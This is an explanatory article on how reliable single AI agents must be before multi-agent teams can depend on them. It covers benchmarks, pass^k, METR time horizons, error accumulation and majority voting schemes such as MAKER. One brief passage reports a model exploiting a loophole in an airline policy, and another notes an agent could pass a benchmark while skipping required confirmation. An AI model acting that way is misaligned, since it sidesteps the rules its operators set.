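# How reliable single AI agents must be before multi-agent systems can depend on them

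## What an AI agent is and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. Agents write code, search the web and handle customer requests. Developers also join them into multi-agent systems, in which two or more agents work on one task and exchange messages or combine their results. People disagree about how reliable a single agent must be before anyone can depend on such a system, partly because they use the words "agent", "team" and "reliable" loosely.

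A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the results to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its January 2026 testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A success rate therefore describes both, and the same model may do better or worse in a different harness.

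### The loop in one everyday task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline desk that handles requests such as moving a customer's flight to the next day. The simulation includes 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a written policy and a second language model that plays the customer.

The agent starts with the policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. It asks for her user ID and reservation number, then calls a tool to look up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket. The agent then has to reason that the policy's ban on flight changes for basic economy tickets applies to this booking. The booking software does not check the rule, so nothing else will catch the problem if the agent misses it.

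The agent then has to plan what to do instead. It can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, but the policy allows that only within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer has travel insurance that covers her reason. So the agent should check when she booked, search for seats on the new date, work out the price, describe the full change to her and wait for an explicit yes. If it cancels the ticket before searching, she may end up with no flight.

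An agent changes things outside the conversation only through tool calls. Each call needs the right tool and the right details. When the agent rebooks a flight, for instance, it has to work out from the passenger's membership tier and cabin how many checked bags she must pay for, then enter that number in the call.

The agent repeats these activities throughout the task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a fixed sequence: the agent retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons about the latest observation, forms or revises a plan, picks one action from the plan, receives the tool's result and stores it. Each pass through the sequence is one step, and a mistake stored in memory at one step becomes input to the next. Words like "plan" and "reason" are shorthand here. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and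 colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying human-like understanding.

Anthropic notes that the outcome of a flight-booking task is whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says the flight is booked. To judge success, Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one correct end state and check that the agent gave the customer the information she needed. They concede that an agent could break the policy by making the correct change without asking for confirmation, and still pass. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

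### How agents are arranged in teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, which differ in which agents can message which others.

The simplest team consists of independent agents. Each works alone, and a program combines their outputs at the end. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the program joined the outputs without comparing them, while other designs let the agents vote.

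In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. The sub-agents do not communicate with each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent splits the request into separate searches, and the sub-agents run them in parallel, each with its own working memory. The lead agent then decides whether to run another round of searches. Once the lead agent has enough information, another agent matches the claims to their sources.

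A decentralised team has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they debate for several rounds until they settle on an answer. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets some sub-agents talk directly. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes a current form of hybrid team in which agents claim work from a shared task list and message one another, usually under a lead agent. Sixteen Claude agents built a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions.

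People can play different roles in these arrangements. A person may assign work and review the results. With Perplexity's Teammates feature, for example, the user gives an agent a standing role, such as monitoring bug reports, and the agent plans the work, does it and returns the result for review (Sugue, 2026, *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*). The person may also have to act. *MUA-RL* (2025), on training agents through conversations with users, includes tests on the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, in which the customer and the agent each have their own tools. An agent can do everything right in such a task and still fail because the customer did not follow the instructions.

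The line between one agent and a team is partly a matter of convention. Kim and colleagues count an agent that reviews its own work as a single agent, because all its decisions pass through one loop. Ten copies of one model, each with its own memory of the task, count as ten agents. For a multi-agent system, Reid and colleagues require only that one agent can affect what another does or knows, and a shared file is enough for that. Under this definition, two coworkers' assistants that edit the same calendar form a multi-agent system, even though nobody designed it.

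Deliberate teams of agents were still uncommon in the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026. The main exception was coding, where orchestrators start sub-agents that work in parallel. Some customer-service systems also had several agents, but typically one agent sorted the query and passed it whole to a specialist, so only one was active at a time. This gives agents few chances to misunderstand each other, so evidence from such systems may not apply to teams whose members exchange messages for hours.

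### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report it as accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completes. Reliability is how dependably the agent does what it is capable of across repeated runs, changed conditions and failures in its surroundings.

Under engineers' older and stricter definition, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a given period under given operating conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that this definition does not yet fit agents because there is no settled notion of failure (the flight-booking cases above show why), there is no fixed list of the requests an agent will meet, and operating conditions shift as websites, tools and users change. As a working substitute, they propose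 twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way, is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Suppose two agents both score 80% on a test. The steady agent solves the same 80% of the tasks on every run and fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run, so we can't distinguish them from a single run of the test.

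Two measures with similar names summarize an agent's results over repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its pass^k on that task is pᵏ and its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The agent's score on each measure is its average over all the tasks.

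| Attempts per task | Steady agent: all succeed (pass^k) | Steady agent: at least one succeeds (pass@k) | Erratic agent: all succeed (pass^k) | Erratic agent: at least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

The steady agent always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, so its score is 0.8 whether we count tasks it completes in every attempt or in at least one. The erratic agent has a 0.8 chance of success on each attempt at any task. Over five attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 0.33 (0.8⁵), and its chance of succeeding at least once is above 0.999 (1 − 0.2⁵).

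Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of one task. Those runs form 28 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of the pairs, and at least one succeeded in 27. For k = 2, the estimates are 15/28, or 0.54, for pass^k and 27/28, or 0.96, for pass@k. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^k, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

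Real agents fall between steady and erratic. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If it had solved the same tasks every time, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and succeeded only about half the time on others, which the single-attempt score doesn't show. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, who phrased the same request differently each time, but real customers do that too. GPT-4o is long out of date, but *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks with many tool calls, still uses pass^k to report success.

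Which measure matters depends on what happens to a failed attempt. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to behave the same way every time. However, pass@k is useful only if a person or program can recognise the successful attempt. Programmers can test five versions of a piece of code and keep the one that passes, but an agent cannot sensibly make five different bookings for the airline customer.

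The erratic agent can be the better team member when a dependable check is available, because it will almost always succeed if allowed to retry. The steady agent fails the same tasks however often it tries. Its advantage is that people can learn which tasks it fails and keep those tasks away from it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a fixed and identifiable set of failures allows targeted debugging and suitable safeguards. If nobody knows which tasks the steady agent fails, much of its advantage disappears. On five different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, either agent has about a 0.33 chance of succeeding at all five.

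An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so some would object that the distinction between accuracy and consistency is temporary. Rabanser and colleagues agree that it disappears at perfect accuracy, but they reply that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents master the old ones.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

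People who call single-agent reliability a precondition for multi-agent systems can mean three different things.

They may mean that it is necessary: no team works unless its members are reliable. One dependable team of undependable agents would refute this.

They may mean that individual reliability is sufficient, so that reliable members guarantee a working team. This is a much stronger claim, and an early version of Anthropic's research system shows how it could fail. The lead agent gave its sub-agents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Even if each search was competent, the team would still have wasted effort and left gaps. Reid and colleagues make the general point that some failures cannot be broken down into failures of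 individual agents.

Or they may mean that a team needs its members to reach some threshold, which can't be set without knowing how the team is built. Suppose a team must succeed 99% of the time and has five agents whose failures are independent. If all five must do their part correctly, each needs a success rate of about 99.8%. If all five attempt the same task and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, each needs only about 60%. Real checkers make mistakes and real agents may fail together, so neither figure is a specification.

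How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because someone reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it acts alone. They consider good reliability scores necessary for deployment but warn against treating them as sufficient. Their claim is about deployment in general, and they leave open when agents that work together amplify or dampen one another's errors.

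There are three competing views on how reliable single agents must be before multi-agent systems can depend on them. The first is that developers must make single agents reliable before combining them, because a team inherits and spreads its members' errors. The second is that developers can build reliable teams from unreliable agents if the team repeats, compares and checks their work. The third is that the team's organisation matters most: how it divides the task, what information each agent receives, and who has the authority to stop a mistake.

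## The view that single agents must be reliable first

The case for making single agents reliable before combining them rests on how errors accumulate. Long work is a chain of steps that each depend on earlier ones, and an uncaught error spoils whatever follows it. Combining agents lengthens the chain, because every handoff of instructions or results is another place where something can go wrong. If these premises hold, a team is less reliable than any of its members, so developers should make the members reliable first.

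In τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, an agent that misreads the fare class when it looks up a booking can fail the task even if it does every later step correctly. If the work were split so that one agent did the lookup, another the search and a third the booking, the third would be less likely to notice the mistake because it would never have seen the original record.

### How small errors add up

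If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing a task of n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is right on 99% of its steps therefore has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99¹⁰⁰).

To complete 100 steps 95% of the time, an agent needs a per-step success rate of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%. That is roughly one error in 2,000 steps, compared with one in 100 for the first agent.

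*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the longest task an agent can complete with a required success rate s. The number of steps n in that task satisfies pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), which the paper calls the horizon length.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps manageable at 50% success | Steps manageable at 95% success |
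|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 51 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 1,386 | 103 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 513 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show up on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing. Developers also have a reason to work on single agents first, since halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles the length of the work it can do.

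Dividing a task among several agents may make it less likely to succeed, because each handoff can fail. Suppose one agent has a 95% chance of completing a task of 100 steps. If several equally good agents divide the same steps, with ten handoffs that each succeed 99% of the time, the team's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 86%.

Sinha and colleagues state the formula's two assumptions, that an agent's accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never corrects itself. They use the formula for illustration, and their experiments show that the first assumption is wrong.

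### The half-life model

The formula is hard to apply to real work because there is no agreed way to count steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

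In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a constant hazard rate might explain METR's results. This means that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a human would need. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so h works as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

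The rationale is again that a longer task contains more subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. In the model, the total risk doesn't depend on how the task is divided, so six ten-minute pieces carry the same risk as one sixty-minute piece. If two agents each have a 50% chance of completing a day's work, the chance that both succeed is 25%, the same as for one such agent doing both days' work. Dividing the work doesn't by itself improve the chance of success, and any trouble at the handoff reduces it.

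Researchers can also test the model by comparing an agent's time horizons at different success rates. If the model is correct, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

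### Testing the half-life on METR's data

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, METR's 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322 given the noise. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the revised horizons as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported the original horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18. The ratios for single agents are evidently too noisy to settle the matter.

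A larger comparison counts against the prediction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalysed METR's individual runs, including those on its 228-task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. For the kind of curve METR fits, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Nine of the ten frontier agents on that suite had a β of 1 or less, and therefore a ratio of 0.25 or less. These nine succeeded less often on tasks shorter than their 50% horizons than a half-life would predict.

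Ord changed his mind by February 2026, when he published *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. There he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, k, to the half-life model. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI agent and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans.

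This revision matters most at high reliability. With a k of 0.6, the agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes, not 35. But METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than his does. The choice of curve matters much less for comparing agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that the half-life curve and METR's curve ranked the models similarly on a set of mathematical programming problems.

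METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, meaning the length of tasks that an agent can complete 99% of the time. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. This gap is a problem for anyone setting a reliability threshold for agents in a team, because a long chain needs each agent to succeed at least 99% of the time, and nobody has a trustworthy measurement of which tasks agents can do that reliably.

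### Some tasks are harder than others

A mix of easier and harder tasks may make an agent's hazard seem to fall during a task even when it is constant for each kind. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate will be about 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, an agent that scored 55% at one hour would score only 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The average for the mixed tasks falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

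Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that the problem is general. When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce exactly the curve METR observes, and so can a mixture in which the hazard rises during every task, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show which explanation is right.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether failures are due to chance. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

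The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data on 26 AI systems. If success depended only on the system and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have either all succeeded or all failed, but 83% did.

The accumulation of small mistakes explains only part of why agents fail on long tasks. An agent with a 50% success rate may reliably complete many tasks and consistently fail many others. This weakens the case for a single reliability threshold, because designers who know which tasks the agent can handle can assign work accordingly. On the tasks it always fails, the agent may lack a necessary ability, so making it more careful at each step might not be enough.

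### Errors that lead to more errors

The pⁿ formula also assumes that an agent is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words, which served as its plan, and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

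With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, even if the total was already wrong, so early mistakes carried forward don't fully explain the fall.

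Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for why accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The growing record of the conversation might make the task harder, or the mistakes in it might influence the models. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so length accounted for part of the decline. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to predict likely text, and a record full of errors makes another error likely. Larger models were no less prone to it.

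Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3's accuracy on turn 100 stayed fairly stable even with errors in the record. Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the thinking version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Those were the leading models of 2025, and their successors are much stronger.

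Longer tasks can still make thinking models less accurate, though, even on the same steps. Zhao gave two open thinking models a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when it had to continue to step 48. With the settings its developers recommend, its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, was about 31 percentage points less accurate on the same steps in a 96-step task than in a 48-step one.

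Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half the effect on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Qwen3-8B also lost accuracy, though only 3.6 percentage points, when Zhao wrote out the input to every calculation so that no error could pass from one step to the next. These were arithmetic exercises for two fairly small models, and agents that use tools may behave differently. Still, they show that a longer task can make an agent less accurate from early on, before it has made any mistake.

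This complicates the debate over Ord's half-life. Zhao used the agreement between repeated runs to look for changes in the hazard during METR's tasks, and found signs that it rises for several frontier agents. But that conclusion holds only if the opening of a long task is no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments show that this assumption can fail. METR records only whether an agent completed the task, so it is impossible to tell from its data whether agents get worse as they go or whether longer tasks are harder throughout.

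### How quickly the horizons are growing

Agents can now do much longer tasks than when Ord proposed his model. METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was so wide because the agent could already do almost everything in the test suite. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

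In November 2026, METR published a new assessment with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), it found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The assessment also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models still fell short of people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

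At that pace, an agent's unreliability on a task of a given length may be temporary. If the half-life model were right and every horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would be 99% reliable on a task about 22 months after first reaching 50%. With a k of 0.6, it would take about three years. Ord's original estimate, based on a seven-month doubling time, was about four years. A developer who waits for reliable agents before building a team would wait years rather than decades, but might miss out on useful work from less reliable agents in the meantime.

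These estimates depend on the accuracy of the time horizons behind them. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The human times are less reliable, and Faisal reports that most of those in the November suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

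Nguyen and Fithian raised a different objection in October 2026. They estimated how difficult each of 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks need not follow the same pattern, so another doubling may represent a larger or smaller improvement than the last.

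The most serious doubt for anyone building a team of agents is whether METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on how agents perform inside those companies. Faisal reports that Naam's time horizons for real work, at an 80% success rate, were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

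Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader index, and did not have results for the same tasks in both settings. But METR's own description of its tasks also supports the existence of a gap. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A developer who judged an agent's reliability by METR's chart would probably overestimate how well it would perform in a company.

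### Where the argument is weaker

Some long work consists of independent tasks. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. An agent that solves 99% of such problems will answer about 990 correctly, and its errors won't affect the other answers. The pⁿ formula would matter only if the user needed all 1,000 to be right. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that can be understood only by knowing what came before.

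Agents also notice and repair many of their errors, and even a modest ability to do so raises their chance of completing a long task. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would have to catch and fix about 95% of its errors.

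Repair can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes spoil correct ones. If the agent in the example also spoiled 0.5% of its correct steps while checking them, its chance of completing 100 steps would drop from 90% to about 55%. The paper also says that self-correction depends on where the feedback comes from. Unlike a bare request to think again, a test failure or a tool's error message gives the agent evidence that something is wrong.

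Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. In METR's original data, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their risk of failure per minute had been constant, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord also notes that the data combine people of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern.

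Supporters of the view can fairly reply that METR's horizons already account for repair. METR scores an agent at the end of a run, after it has had every chance to fix its own mistakes, so the remaining failures are those it could not repair. For a team, p is best understood as the chance that a step leaves no lasting error, rather than the chance that the agent gets it right the first time.

Not every lasting error ruins the work. An agent that is right on 99% of its steps has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 steps, but a 92% chance of making at most two and a 98% chance of making at most three. A research report may still be useful with three minor errors. At the airline desk, an agent that searches the wrong date can easily search again, but it may not be able to undo a ticket cancellation. An agent therefore needs to be most reliable on actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

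The premise about joining agents is the weakest of the three. A second agent adds handoffs but can also catch errors that the first one missed, and whether a team amplifies its members' errors depends on which effect is larger. Dividing the work can also make the steps easier. When Zhao set the second half of the 48-step calculation as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to the level of the short task. An orchestrator could do the same by splitting a long job among agents that each start afresh, but it would need a way to check that the value it passed on was correct.

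## The view that reliable teams can be built from unreliable agents

Some developers have several agents do the same small piece of work and keep the answer that most of them give, rather than wait for an agent that almost never makes mistakes. Long before language models existed, mathematicians worked out when this succeeds in two classic results, both of which require the parts to meet a minimum standard.

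### Von Neumann's unreliable switches

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines made of switches that fail at random. Each switch gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. In a long chain of switches, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

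His remedy was to run three copies of the machine and feed their outputs into a "majority organ", a component that outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

But the majority organ can fail too, so the final error rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When a machine repeats this kind of vote many times, its error rate settles at a low level only if ε is below one-sixth. Even then, the machine can't be more reliable than its last component. With components that fail 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10%.

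Even in the most favourable case, components must fail less than one-sixth of the time. Von Neumann's proof for networks in general needed a failure rate below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the number of components for every extra layer of the calculation. He also designed a more economical scheme, multiplexing, which requires a failure rate below 1.07%. It replaces each wire with a large bundle and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to average eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make errors about 1,600 times rarer.

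Von Neumann admitted that it would be more realistic to let failures depend on one another. He assumed independence because it was simpler.

### Condorcet's voters

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is about a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one-half, and that whether one voter is right doesn't affect whether another is. Under these assumptions, and with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

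If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority vote less accurate, and with 101 voters it is right about 2% of the time.

Condorcet's threshold is one-half rather than one-sixth or less because he assumed the votes are counted correctly. With a perfect majority organ, von Neumann's three copies would also beat one copy whenever each was right more than half the time. Teams of agents are usually closer to Condorcet's case, since an ordinary program can count their votes.

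Independence is harder to achieve. Jurors who vote in secret may still make the same mistake because they all heard the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two main assumptions. Votes may be independent when the evidence is held fixed, but if that evidence is misleading, most voters will be wrong.

The same tension arises when one model answers a question many times. Each answer is a separate random draw, so the answers to that question are independent. But majority voting improves accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time on that question, and a good average over many questions doesn't guarantee this. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting made two small models less accurate on most of a set of 198 hard science problems. Accuracy varied from problem to problem 17 times as much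 for one model, and 25 times as much for the other, as it would have if the problems had all been equally hard.

### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to agents on a much larger scale. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

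MAKER gives every move to a new agent. The agent's prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt. The agents don't see the full history, so a long record can't distract them.

Several agents receive the same prompt for each move, and a program counts identical replies. The program collects more replies until one has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, a score of 3–0 decides the move, but voting continues at 3–1.

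MAKER also discards replies that are too long or badly formatted and prompts the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that once a model's reasoning about a simple move went wrong, it tended to become circular, and the reply was often badly formatted as well. In the main experiment, about one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

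### How many votes a step needs

Suppose an agent gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

For every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the rival k ahead. The first contains k more correct votes than wrong ones and the second contains k fewer, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The probability that the vote picks the correct answer is therefore:

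1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99 and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which is still too often for a task of a million steps. Raising k to 4 reduces this to about once in 96 million.

A task of s steps succeeds only if every vote does, so its chance of success is the formula above raised to the power s. To reach a target chance t, the smallest sufficient k is the following, rounded up to a whole number:

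ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

The correct answer gains an average of 2p − 1 votes on its rival with each reply, so getting k votes ahead takes about k/(2p − 1) replies. For a million steps and a 95% chance of overall success, the results are as follows.

| Chance that one agent gets a step right | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Votes for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 | 3 million |
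| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 million |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 210 million |
| 0.51 | 420 | 21,000 | 21 billion |

Without voting, an agent could make at most about one error in 20 million steps to have the same chance of finishing. With voting, agents that are wrong one time in ten are good enough, at about three times the cost of agents that are wrong one time in 1,000. The cost rises steeply as p falls toward one-half, and below one-half no value of k is large enough.

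Real agents often do somewhat better than this, because their wrong votes are split among different answers. The correct answer can then win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of moves to estimate p and the cost of each. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move but would have cost more overall. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong both times. Its estimated error rate required a k of 3.

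The system then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Three rounds of voting settled most of them, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that.

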